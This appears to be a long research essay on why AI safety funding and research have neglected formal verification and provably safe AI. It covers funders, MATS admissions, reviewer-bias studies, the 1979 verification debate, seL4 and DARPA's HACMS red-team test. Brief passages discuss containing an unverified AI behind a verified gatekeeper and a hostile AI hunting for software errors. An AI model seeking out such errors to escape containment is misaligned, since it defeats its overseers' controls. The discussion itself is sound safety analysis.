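Most funders in any field would lack training in formal methods, because so few people can write proofs about software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the number worldwide at perhaps a few hundred and says that the work requires PhD-level training. Some formal methods tools are easier to use, so more people have useful training. But even if one computer science graduate in a hundred had it, a random team of ten graduates would include nobody with it about 90 per cent of the time. So a small team of grantmakers will probably have no formal methods specialist, in AI safety or elsewhere.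 Evidence about people who did have the training, or about whether the lack of it affected decisions, would be more informative.

### Grantmakers and their advisers

Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's programme area on technical AI safety, fits the training explanation fairly well. Her Open Philanthropy staff biography and a later Schmidt Sciences profile, both titled *Ajeya Cotra*, don't mention formal methods. The staff biography lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley. She joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 as a research analyst, and her early projects included comparing the returns to funding work on different global catastrophes and investigating whether cage-free housing is better for hens. The Schmidt Sciences profile describes her as running programmes for empirical machine learning research. One of them put $25 million into benchmarks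 for AI agents, five times what Open Philanthropy contributed to the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems.

But short biographies can omit work on verification, as two of Jacob Steinhardt's do. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* describes him as a Berkeley statistics professor and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with interests that include robustness, security and learning human values. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from the MATS fellowship programme, where he is a mentor, lists AI control, evaluations, interpretability and several other topics. Yet in 2018 he published *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, together with a certificate that its error rate could not exceed 35 per cent if an attacker changed each pixel by at most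 a tenth of its full range.

Liang, a Stanford professor, received $1.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, much more than Clark Barrett received. Liang's group was also working on proofs, so the difference between the grants is weaker evidence of the funder's attitude to proof than it first seems.

The feasibility explanation requires advisers like Steinhardt, who had proved things about neural networks and could tell a funder how hard it was. His work later moved towards experiments. ML Anthology's publication list *Steinhardt, Jacob* includes papers from 2022 on detecting unfamiliar data, predicting how often a model will fail on it, and getting past defences against corrupted training data. He may have found certification disappointing, or he may have become interested in something else. He advised Open Philanthropy, but that does not show that it ever asked him about provably safe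 AI. His certificates came from mathematical optimisation, so he would have been a better judge of proofs about neural networks than of plans to verify an operating system in Lean.

ARIA put people who knew the approach in charge of its programme. The first director was Dalrymple. His successor, Nora Ammann, has spent nearly a decade on AI safety, and ARIA lists formal verification and guarantees built into hardware among her subjects. So the funder with the most relevant knowledge also gave the most money, as the training explanation predicts. However, by the time an agency appoints an advocate of an approach to run a programme, it has largely decided to fund that approach. Dalrymple's knowledge may have persuaded ARIA, or ARIA may have wanted the programme and looked for someone who could run it.

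Some supporters of provably safe AI came from fields other than formal methods. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* describes a grant for an AI tool that will write, review and check formal specifications for code. Miyazono, who runs the project at the non-profit Atlas Computing, has a doctorate in applied physics. Tegmark is also a physicist, and Bengio is known for his work in deep learning. A lack of formal methods training evidently did not stop any of them from supporting the approach. It could still make support less common on average, which a few prominent examples can't confirm or rule out.

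### Mentors and the people they train

Mentors probably influence the field's choice of methods as much as funders do, because new researchers mostly learn the methods their mentors use. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a fellowship that places early-career researchers with mentors for about three months, and some receive longer extensions. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's cohort as its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. One mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, has worked with about 60 fellows over the years. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research pitch projects to fellows in a shared group of empirical streams. According to MATS, fellows from these streams often take long-term safety jobs at the same three organisations. If some of them become mentors, they will pass on the preference for experiments,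 even if nobody has rejected proofs.

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, none of them named after formal methods, but there have been individual streams on the subject. One, from about 2025, was called *Provably Safe AI*, the same title as Goldhaber and Omohundro's post. Its research question was whether frontier AI could help to build detailed world models, or to produce agents together with proofs about them. It listed five mentors: Jason Gross, Bengio and three researchers working with Bengio at Mila. Only Gross had a stated background in programming languages and proof assistants. He wanted applicants who liked at least one of complexity theory, analysis, number theory, formal logic or "bashing inequalities", and he did not require experience with Lean or Rocq.

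In autumn 2026 MATS had about eight streams in its theory track, and one of them, led by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, included formal specification. MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)* describes work on realistic security tests for AI agents, provable defences against attacks on models, and formal ways to specify what an agent may safely do. MATS thus had at least one relevant stream around 2025 and at least one in 2026, among dozens of others. These were very few, but they show that MATS did not exclude the subject.

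Dvijotham also connects MATS with an earlier group at DeepMind. In 2019 he, Pushmeet Kohli, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal published *Towards Robust and Verified AI*, which describes DeepMind's work on testing whether neural networks meet a specification, training them to meet it, and proving that they do. DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, therefore employed people who could prove properties of neural networks five years before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, and its safety researchers could ask them what proofs could do.

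Like Steinhardt, though, Dvijotham came to verification from outside formal methods. He writes on his website, *Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham*, that most of his work uses mathematical tools from optimisation and control theory. Both men had verified neural networks, but a count of people trained in formal methods might leave them out. The premise that safety researchers lacked the background looks stronger if only people with that training count. But it seems fairer here to include anyone who had verified a neural network, because they could have explained to a funder where the proofs run into trouble.

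MATS's analysis of its own admissions shows how a candidate's field can affect selection. In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied. According to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, language models graded applicants to the empirical track, weighting research skills at 50 per cent of the overall score, technical skills at 35 per cent and soft skills at 15 per cent. The research score was multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if adjacent and by 0.60 if distant.

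An applicant who gets 80 out of 100 on everything would have a total of 80 with directly relevant experience, 74 with adjacent experience and 64 with distant experience. Perfect marks for technical and soft skills would raise the lowest of these totals only to 74. About 600 people advanced to the next stage, so a penalty of that size could easily decide whether an applicant was one of them. Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical skills score and mathematics a fifth, so mathematics was worth 7 per cent of the total.

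A specialist in proof assistants who applied to run experiments on language models could well have lost points this way. That may be reasonable, since someone who has never trained a model will need time to learn. The same specialist might have got the full multiplier for a stream on formal specification, if one was available.

The mentors themselves were less put off by mathematicians. Among applicants to the eight interpretability streams, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 3.2 times the odds that at least one stream would rank the applicant. For machine learning engineering, the figure was about 1.3. (MATS reports logistic regression coefficients of 1.16 and 0.23, and exponentiating them gives these odds ratios.) Only 41 of the 604 applicants were ranked, so the estimates are rough. Still, they make it hard to believe that safety mentors avoid proofs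 because they dislike mathematics.

### Literatures that pass each other by

The best-documented complaint that safety researchers don't know related work concerns interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. *Alignment Gaps*, written by an Ericsson employee, surveyed four areas of alignment research and found that papers often leave out closely related academic work. Verification researchers can translate some networks exactly into logical formulas, then use a solver to check claims about every possible input, such as that any input in one set leads to an output in another. They can also extract rules that explain a network's behaviour and prove that the rules hold. *Alignment Gaps* says that interpretability researchers should at least know about this work.

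The survey was quick, and its author admits to a bias towards formal methods and to knowing less about machine learning. One reader replied that the survey was like asking why a paper on human psychology had not cited research on mice. The reader thought that someone studying a deep neural network did not need to consider methods for explaining decision trees. The author answered that researchers need only search briefly for similar work, then mention it, explain why it did not apply, or try it.

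The author says one of the main interpretability papers was right to explain why the usual approximate methods of explaining models were unsuitable. If similar papers had explained why verification was unsuitable, that would be good evidence of an informed judgement. A missing citation is much harder to interpret. The author suggests that researchers may be ignorant of the work, but that they may instead leave it out on purpose, or know some of it and dismiss the rest too quickly.

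Formal methods researchers are not the only ones who complain that safety researchers overlook existing work. *Alignment Gaps* complains that a well-known proposal to have AI systems debate each other ignores some two decades of research on formal models of argument. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods and do not engage with mainstream conferences. These researchers work on the same neural networks as the safety field and use much the same methods. If safety researchers overlook even them, the reasons they neglect verification may have little to do with formal methods in particular.

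Transformer gives some more ordinary reasons for the separation. Many safety researchers expect human-level AI within a few years and feel they cannot wait months for conference review. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been recruiting for a new team, says that hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds many of the training programmes. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. A verification specialist outside these circles might be passed over even by people who think well of verification.

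Co-authorship data can measure this kind of separation, but nobody seems to have used it to study formal methods. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same camp. The separation shrank when they shuffled the camp labels at random, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The method would work equally well for safety and formal methods, but a study would need to include the specialist verification conferences where much of the relevant work appears. Roytburg and Miller left these out and chose conferences on machine learning, language, ethics and security.

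### A recommendation from outsiders

In June 2020 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a list of promising careers beyond its usual recommendations, and becoming an expert on formal verification was among those it was "particularly excited about". It suggested that proof assistants might help to solve the alignment problem by making it possible to create AI systems with provable properties. It also said that it had not looked into the subject much, so its enthusiasm is some evidence against the idea that a lack of training lowers support.

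The list came from asking six advisers which careers more people in the effective altruism community should explore. If two of them suggested the same career and it met the other criteria, staff presumed in its favour and then spent a little time looking into it. A career could therefore get onto the list without any of the staff having read much about it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that he saw no way for the career to have much impact on AI risk. The list's author found Shah's explanation fairly persuasive but did not feel able to judge it, and promised to pass it on to the organisation's AI specialists. 80,000 Hours' later profile, *Formal verification expert*, still calls the career potentially high-impact but labels it "under-researched". It describes the investigation as shallow, with several interviews and at least half a day of reading, and links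 to the criticism.

Here the outsiders began with a favourable view, and someone who knew more made them more cautious. This is only one case, and including a paragraph in a list of career ideas is a much smaller commitment than making a grant. But the training explanation requires that ignorance make people less favourable to formal methods, and here it seems to have made them more favourable.

Another commenter had done research with proof assistants for much of an undergraduate degree and was more hopeful than Shah, partly because the tools were still immature and could improve a great deal. This was probably Asya Bergal, although the identification rests on a first name used in a related discussion. If so, the future grantmaker had the background that funders supposedly lacked. Coefficient Giving's *Asya Bergal* lists her arrival in April 2021, a computer science degree from MIT, research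 at the organisation AI Impacts and a job at a cryptocurrency hedge fund. It does not mention proof assistants, so anyone relying on it would have counted her, like Steinhardt, among those without training in formal methods.

### How an evaluator's field can affect a score

It is natural to assume that people give lower scores to proposals they do not understand, but the effect depends on the proposal and on how competitive the funding is. Suppose that an evaluator forms an impression of a proposal and knows that the impression may be wrong. A sensible evaluator will then settle on a score somewhere between that impression and the average quality of such proposals:

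score = average + w × (impression − average)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the evaluator can trust the impression. An expert might have w = 0.8 and an outsider w = 0.3. Suppose the average proposal deserves 5 out of 10, and both evaluators' impression of an excellent one is 8. The expert gives it 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4, and the outsider gives it 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.9. If funding requires a score of at least 7, only the expert funds it.

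Now suppose a poor proposal gives both of them an impression of 2. The expert scores it 2.6 and the outsider scores it 4.1. If money is plentiful and the threshold is 4, the outsider would fund both proposals and the expert only the good one. A lack of knowledge pulls scores towards the middle. This reduces support when money is scarce and only outstanding work is funded, as in much research funding, but it can increase support when the standard is low.

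The outsider may also be wrong about the average. Someone who has heard that formal methods never scale will start from 3 rather than 5, and someone impressed by the phrase "mathematical proof" may start from 7. The advisers to 80,000 Hours perhaps made something like the second mistake.

Expertise can also bias an evaluator for or against work in her own field. She may favour it because she cares about the questions or would benefit if the field grew. Or she may judge it more harshly because she knows its weaknesses and remembers researchers making the same promises before. The effect of hiring better-informed evaluators therefore depends on both how much they know and which way they are biased.

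Danielle Li tried to measure knowledge and bias separately in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had previously cited the applicant's work. Because better scientists are cited more, she compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on the panel. NIH panels have both permanent and temporary members, and the permanent ones have more influence, so she looked at how many of each applicant's close reviewers were permanent. If an applicant with more permanent close reviewers does better than the quality of the work would justify, the permanent members are probably showing favour.

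Li measured the quality of applications by later publications and citations, including those from research that the NIH had turned down. She found that reviewers favoured work in their own area. Among applications of equal quality, each extra permanent panel member who worked close to the applicant's area raised the chance of funding by a few per cent. But these reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in that area. The benefit of their knowledge outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders would probably have made funding decisions worse.

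*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, reports a different result from an experiment at a leading US medical school. The researchers randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 evaluators, who scored 15 each. They then measured how far each proposal was from the evaluator's own expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, and also to highly novel ones. Because the assignment was random, experts could not have scored lower merely because they received worse proposals. The researchers argue that self-interest does not explain the lower scores either, and think it more likely that evaluators notice more faults in work they know well.

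The two results can both be true, because Li studied panels whose members discuss applications and may speak up for a colleague's line of research, whereas the evaluators in the experiment scored proposals alone. Li's result suggests that verification experts would favour provably safe AI, as the training explanation requires, while Boudreau and colleagues' result suggests that they would judge it more strictly than deep learning researchers would.

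*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), by Lindell Bromham and colleagues, analysed 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had to list the research fields their project involved, and Bromham's team placed these fields on a tree, with two branches of physics close together and physics and history far apart. The further apart a proposal's fields were, the less likely it was to be funded, even after allowing for the number of collaborators, the main research field and the type of institution.

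A proposal for provably safe AI may combine logic, machine learning and a model of some part of the physical world, so it too could be less likely to win funding. But Bromham and colleagues did not know who had reviewed the proposals they studied. The interdisciplinary ones may have failed because reviewers understood only part of them, or because good research across several fields is harder to plan.

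### From research councils to AI safety

The reviewers in these studies of medical research were all familiar with biomedicine, and "distant" reviewers worked in another part of it. A deep learning researcher judging a proposal about proof assistants may be much further from the subject. The effects could then be larger, or they could differ in kind, because an evaluator who knows she doesn't understand a proposal can ask for help. AI safety funders rely heavily on advisers, whereas an NIH panel member is expected to form her own view.

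An advantage of a few per cent from an extra sympathetic reviewer would do little to explain why one approach has a few dozen researchers and another has many hundreds. Small advantages can add up if a grant this year pays for students who apply for grants in five years, but none of these studies followed a field long enough to observe that.

Li could also compare reviewers' opinions with publications and citations, but there is no comparable measure of whether a grant reduced the risk from advanced AI. If formal methods experts gave provably safe AI higher scores than other evaluators did, nobody could yet tell whether they had recognised its quality or were favouring their own subject.

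All three studies cover only what happens after someone has written a proposal. In AI safety, the more important choice may come earlier, when a funder decides what to invite. Open Philanthropy's deep learning round, for example, did not invite verification work, so a specialist in it had no reviewer to persuade. A lack of knowledge could have a large effect at that stage, because a funder can leave an approach out of a call for proposals without reading about it. But a funder who had studied verification and thought it hopeless might have written the same call.

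## The same dispute about proving software correct

Software companies had to decide whether to pay for proofs long before AI safety funders did, and most decided against it. Few of their programmers could have written a proof, but some experts on proofs also advised against them. The dispute has gone on long enough that we can see which predictions came true.

### The case against verification in 1979

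The best-known attack was *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). Perlis had won the first Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so this was criticism from inside the field. The paper begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone explains a proof to colleagues and, if they find it interesting, writes it up. Referees and readers look for mistakes, and other mathematicians restate the result, generalise it and use it. In one example, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. Then a new proof from a third group supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went away to reconsider.

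De Millo and colleagues argued that a program's verification could never go through this process, because nobody would want to read it. A verification is extremely long, and its steps are shallow algebra with no idea worth telling a friend about, so people could only take it on faith or ignore it.

De Millo and colleagues also objected to the specification. Users' requirements are informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no proof covers the translation. Real specifications are long, peculiar and always changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Supporters of verification hoped to prove small algorithms correct and build large systems out of them. De Millo and colleagues replied that over half the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered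 unverifiable. They also saw no reason to expect a proof to hold after even a single line changed.

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and comes back to find a 20,000-line verification and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the code matches its specification, but not how it will behave outside the limits that the specification assumes. Worse, people who trust a proof may remove their other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had already made no special provision for errors in running programs because they expected every program to be verified. In any case, De Millo and colleagues thought that no real program would ever pass verification.

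They closed with a milder request, asking colleagues not to make verification the only line of research. They said they were trying to argue against verification rather than abolish it.

### The replies

Leslie Lamport, who later won a Turing Award himself, was among those who wrote to the journal. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he grants that the paper made excellent observations. His complaint is that it offered a choice between ignoring verification altogether and an unrealistic version that only its most naive supporters wanted. (He admits that there were quite a few of them.)

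The objection that proofs go unread is much weaker now. Nobody needs to read 20,000 lines of algebra if a small program can check them and people can read that program. Many users rely on the same checker for unrelated proofs, and any of them may notice a fault in it. This is close to the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought verification could never have. People still have to read and argue over the specification, however, because the checker can't tell whether it is the right one.

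In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published a further critique. He argued that a proof is about an abstract program, and that no deduction can establish what a running program, which is a physical process, will do. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, takes a more practical view. He points out that programmers always assume things they know to be false, such as that the hardware and the compiler never fail. Someone has to deal with each assumption, but not necessarily by proof, and an engineer worried about overheating, for example, can fit a better fan.

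### Whether the paper set computing back

Omohundro's claim that the 1979 paper set computing back by decades is true only if a good deal of verification would have happened without it. There is some evidence that the paper put people off verification. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a business computing manager, thanked the journal for the first article he had enjoyed since joining its parent society in 1973. He said the article's practical value was to explain why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs. But he also found the journal arcane and of no practical use, so he probably would not have sought such proofs anyway.

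The timing is a bigger problem for Omohundro's argument. De Millo and colleagues observed that nobody had yet verified a single working system, so their paper can't have caused that lack. Research also continued afterwards. In the early 1980s two groups independently developed model checking, in which an algorithm examines every state that a finite system can reach, and chip designers came to use it widely. The field may well have lost some students and sympathetic managers because of the paper, but it is hard to believe that the paper delayed it by decades when computers and proof tools had so far to go.

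### Hoare's explanation

Tony Hoare published a logic for reasoning about programs in 1969, so he had more reason than most to want proofs to succeed. By the mid-1990s he accepted that the predicted disasters had not happened. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare 1996) cites an analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributable to dependence on computers. Only about ten were due to software errors, and most of those came from a couple of cases of miscalculated radiation doses. Of the projects that were cancelled or failed to deliver, he said, by far the greatest number had begun to fail while people were still working out what the customer needed. Better management at that stage would have helped those projects more than a proof that the code met the wrong specification.

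Hoare also explained how ordinary debugging could work so well. Users follow the same few paths through a program, so the errors on those paths soon show up and programmers remove them. A typical error that remains might cause trouble once in 5,000 years. If users still find a hundred such errors a year, the program must contain about 500,000 of them. At a hundred corrections a year, removing a fifth of them would take a thousand years. Hoare concluded that after a certain point it is better to leave the remaining errors alone.

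Hoare credited research on proof with improving the languages that everyone uses, for example by giving a scientific basis to strict checks on types of data. He thought a twenty-year gap between theory and practice was healthy, and praised industry's good sense in not hurrying. He did complain that many or most practitioners had never studied formal methods, or even computing, at university, and he wanted courses for them at work. But he advised specialists keen on rigorous proof to concentrate on a few critical parts of large systems, where tests can miss timing errors for years. So he agreed that training was lacking, but did not think that trained engineers would, or should, prove most of their code.

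### What the specialists blamed in 2020

In June 2020 Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, asked specialists what was limiting wider use of formal methods in industry. They listed 230 prominent people in the field, cut the list to 170 for reasons of space, and received 130 replies, a response rate of 76 per cent. The question was one of thirty, and respondents could choose up to twelve answers.

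| Limiting factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Poor integration into the industrial design cycle | 66.9% |
| Steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers are not aware of formal methods | 57.7% |
| Too costly, with no perceived immediate added value | 26.9% |
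| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

Lack of training was the most common answer, chosen by nearly three times as many people as chose cost. This is the best evidence from software for something like the training explanation. But respondents could choose both training and tools. The percentages correspond to 93 people for training and 87 for tools, out of 130, so at least 50 chose both. A steep learning curve is also partly a cost, since a company pays its engineers while they learn.

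The respondents were also all formal methods specialists. People who have spent their careers on a method are more likely to think that outsiders misunderstand it than that something else works better. Garavel and colleagues did not separately survey managers who had tried formal methods and given them up. Still, the specialists also criticized their own field. Two-thirds blamed academic tools, which many of them build, and some commented that colleagues had oversold the methods before they were mature. Thirty-eight per cent said that people could "definitely" or "probably" design trustworthy systems without formal methods. One respondent gave a different explanation from Omohundro's, blaming a bad reputation on the formal methods of the 1980s, which some industrial standards still mention.

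The answers about profit suggest why so few engineers had the training. Only 15 per cent of respondents thought that formal methods paid for themselves immediately, while 59 per cent expected a profit in the medium and long term. A manager who had to meet this year's budget could therefore understand formal methods well and still reject them. Several respondents said that in hardware there was virtually no gap between research and practice. Chip companies recruit from much the same universities as software companies, but they have more to gain from proofs because they cannot fix a faulty chip with an update. They found or trained the people they needed.

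### Two systems that worked

By then, researchers had shown they could verify a real system. The seL4 kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed its main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 67 in the imaginary example of 1979.

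The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with little more than two for designing and writing the kernel. The team spent roughly nine of the 20 on reusable tools and methods, and estimated that proving a second, similar kernel correct would take about six person-years. While proving the C code correct, they found 144 faults that earlier testing and use had missed.

Klein's team proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows, so an attacker cannot, for example, exploit a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. In 2009 they still had to assume that the compiler, about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. For some versions of the kernel, researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled program matched the C code. They also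 proved that the kernel enforces limits on which programs can read or alter each other's data. The proofs still depend on the hardware working correctly, so they no longer apply if a faulty memory chip changes a bit.

The team's experience also contradicts what De Millo and colleagues said about changes. One new system call took a day to design and implement and less than a week to verify. A much larger set of features took one and a half to two person-years to re-verify, about a third of the verification effort up to then. The team did not have to start the proof again in either case.

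DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, used seL4 in vehicles. Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and DARPA hired professional attackers to break in. In a 2015 test, the attackers had six weeks and began with control of the helicopter's camera software, as if they had already breached the outer defences. They could crash the camera software but could not get out of that part of the system or interfere with the flight controls.

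The camera ran on an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux. Safety depended on the kernel isolating it from the rest of the system, much as a gatekeeper is supposed to contain an unverified AI system. But the kernel controls only which parts of the system can communicate, so it would not stop a hijacked camera from sending the operator a false picture through a permitted channel. The proofs also did not cover radio jamming. The attackers' failure is a test result, and a different team, or the same team with more than six weeks, might have succeeded.

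### How far the precedent carries over

The software record partly supports the training explanation. Few engineers could write proofs, and specialists thought this slowed adoption. But the record gives much less reason to believe that training alone would have changed decisions about adoption. Hoare knew as much about proving programs correct as almost anyone, and he thought industry was right to wait. Chip companies acquired the skills once they wanted them, and AI safety funders could probably have done the same. In the LessWrong discussion of *Why don't people use formal methods?*, a reader who had once worked close to the formal methods community called it much bigger than academic AI safety. With that many specialists to recruit or consult, the funders' own lack of training cannot be the full explanation, and why they didn't ask for more help remains unexplained.

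As for the feasibility explanation, the record shows that well-informed people sometimes do examine proof-based methods and reject them, but that they can be wrong about what is impossible. De Millo and colleagues said that verifying any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task was basically impossible, and thirty years later seL4 was a strong counterexample. They were much closer to right about the expense and about the difficulty of saying what a program should do. So when an expert in formal methods says that provably safe AI can never work, that claim deserves more suspicion than a warning that it would be expensive.

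AI differs from ordinary software in ways that help each side. Hoare's half a million leftover errors were harmless because nobody was looking for them. A hostile and capable AI system would look for such errors, and the good record of unproved software would then be little comfort. Companies could also learn from failures, because they could usually fix a program after it went wrong. Some of the failures that AI safety researchers worry about would leave nobody able to fix anything. These two differences make proof more valuable for AI than it was for billing software.

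The amount of work that past proofs took may also be a poor guide, now that AI can write proofs. In the 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The figure of twenty person-years for a kernel could soon be as outdated as the tools of 1979.

AI compares worst with seL4 on the specification. The kernel's specification concerns memory, messages and permissions, which are already formal objects inside a computer. The LessWrong reader who had worked close to the formal methods community also said that a main worry in AI safety is that nobody can write down what an AI should optimise. Even a narrower requirement usually involves the physical world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the internal workings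 of the onboard software but not the landing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, accepts that the systems people verify today are simpler than the ones it has in mind, and that verifying them already takes a great deal of labour. It relies on AI to help build both the models and the proofs. For the French railway, an AI would have to work out the 3,000 pay rates, and someone in the payroll office would have to be able to tell whether they were right.

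## What researchers trained in both fields concluded

Researchers who have both written machine-checked proofs and worked on trained models can judge provably safe AI from their own experience of both fields. But few of them have published an opinion, and those who have were often judging different proposals.

### Surveys of specialists

Garavel and colleagues surveyed the most distinguished group, with three Turing Award winners among their 130 respondents in 2020. But they asked about formal methods in research, industry and education, so the answers show little about what the respondents thought of AI safety.

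Gopal Sarma, Rachel Steratore, Sunny Bhatt and colleagues came closer in 2026, when they asked formal methods specialists how important and how tractable various applications to AI safety were. Society Speaks' discussion page *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) carries what appears to be the summary of their study. The question there is whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, a much narrower question than whether they could make AI safe.

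The infrastructure includes the software that trains a model, stores it and delivers its answers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project involving researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL to build provably correct software for serving language models. Many customers' queries run on the same graphics processor, and a fault in the serving software could break the isolation between them. A proof could rule out such a fault without anyone knowing what the model computes, so it would hold even if the model gave lethal medical advice. A specialist could therefore give verified infrastructure the highest rating and still think that nobody will ever prove a chatbot's advice safe.

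*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) listed 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. 53 people from universities, companies and civil society rated some of these areas from 1 to 5 on importance (how likely the research was to reduce harm significantly) and tractability (whether $10 million could buy significant progress). The separate scores are useful here because training in verification mainly helps people judge tractability.

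O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only areas in which they had expertise. This reduces the influence of people who have heard of Lean but never used it, but it also means that each average depends on very few people. If every respondent rated ten areas, there would be 530 pairs of scores, or about five for each area. The five who rated formal verification would mostly be people who had chosen to work on it.

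*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda. It says verification cannot remove every risk, but that securing just the parts people can define formally would leave AI agents with substantially fewer ways to exploit a system. People who understood formal methods but doubted the ambitious proposals would take much the same position, but so would people who were enthusiastic about both and were writing a security agenda.

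### The sceptics

Of the sceptics, Zac Hatfield-Dodds had the best opportunity to be persuaded. He attended the workshop where the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI was taking shape, and then declined to become a co-author. He works at Anthropic, and programmers know him for Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The user writes a general property, and the tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, the property could be the same formula that a prover would use, and on a 32-bit machine a single value such as n = 100,000 would expose the fault. Hatfield-Dodds has spent years helping programmers use specifications. He questions how much a proof would add, and whether anyone can write the specifications that AI safety needs.

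He was judging the whole framework, including its use for AI systems that act in the world. He called formal verification overrated, which does not mean useless, and he wanted some of the research to go ahead.

Another commenter, who had spent part of a PhD on program synthesis (automatically constructing a program from a specification of what it should do), broadly agreed with him. The description fits Rohin Shah, who began his doctorate in that subject, switched to AI safety and later joined DeepMind. Shah's objection made 80,000 Hours more cautious about recommending formal verification as a career. If he was the commenter, the two objections came from one person and should count once.

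Ramana Kumar was a leading developer of CakeML, a compiler with a proof that its machine code does what the original program says, before he too worked on AI safety at DeepMind. In 2022 he and Shah wrote a paper with five others on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Another of the seven, Jonathan Uesato, had worked on DeepMind's methods for verifying neural networks. So three of the seven had a background in proof or program synthesis, and they were running experiments.

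Their change of subject is weaker evidence than a stated opinion, since people also change jobs for money, colleagues or curiosity. The paper itself does not count against proof either. According to its subtitle, correct specifications are not enough for correct goals, which is a warning about training. An advocate of gatekeepers could cite the paper in support, because a gatekeeper would check a system's outputs whatever goal the system had acquired.

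Quinn Dougherty came to AI safety with a background in formal verification. In 2021, Dougherty asked whether a career in formal verification was a good way to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and put the probability that it was not at between two-thirds and three-quarters. The remaining chance of a quarter to a third is a reason for an individual graduate to choose another career, but it could easily justify a field with several hundred researchers assigning a few dozen to the problem, which is roughly how many Arb Research found.

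A commenter on Dougherty's post thought that people capable of this would do more good working directly on alignment. This is a serious objection, because hardly anyone can write long machine-checked proofs, and those who can tend to have other options. But someone could expect provably safe AI to work eventually and still want the few suitable people to do something more urgent. The objection therefore fits neither explanation very well, although it would also keep the number of researchers small.

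### How Dougherty's view changed

Dougherty went on to write a newsletter about progress in guaranteed safe AI and helped build a test of whether language models can write verified programs. Dougherty's view had changed only partly, however. In the 2025 essay on formal methods and AI safety, Dougherty still considered proofs about neural networks a nonstarter, but was enthusiastic about proving things about the ordinary software around a network, including software meant to contain an AI system or keep attackers out.

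Dougherty learned a great deal between 2021 and 2025 and became much more hopeful about narrow uses, but remained doubtful about ambitious ones, as the feasibility explanation predicts. Language models also became far better at writing proofs in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the new hope came from what Dougherty learned and how much from better tools.

### The supporters

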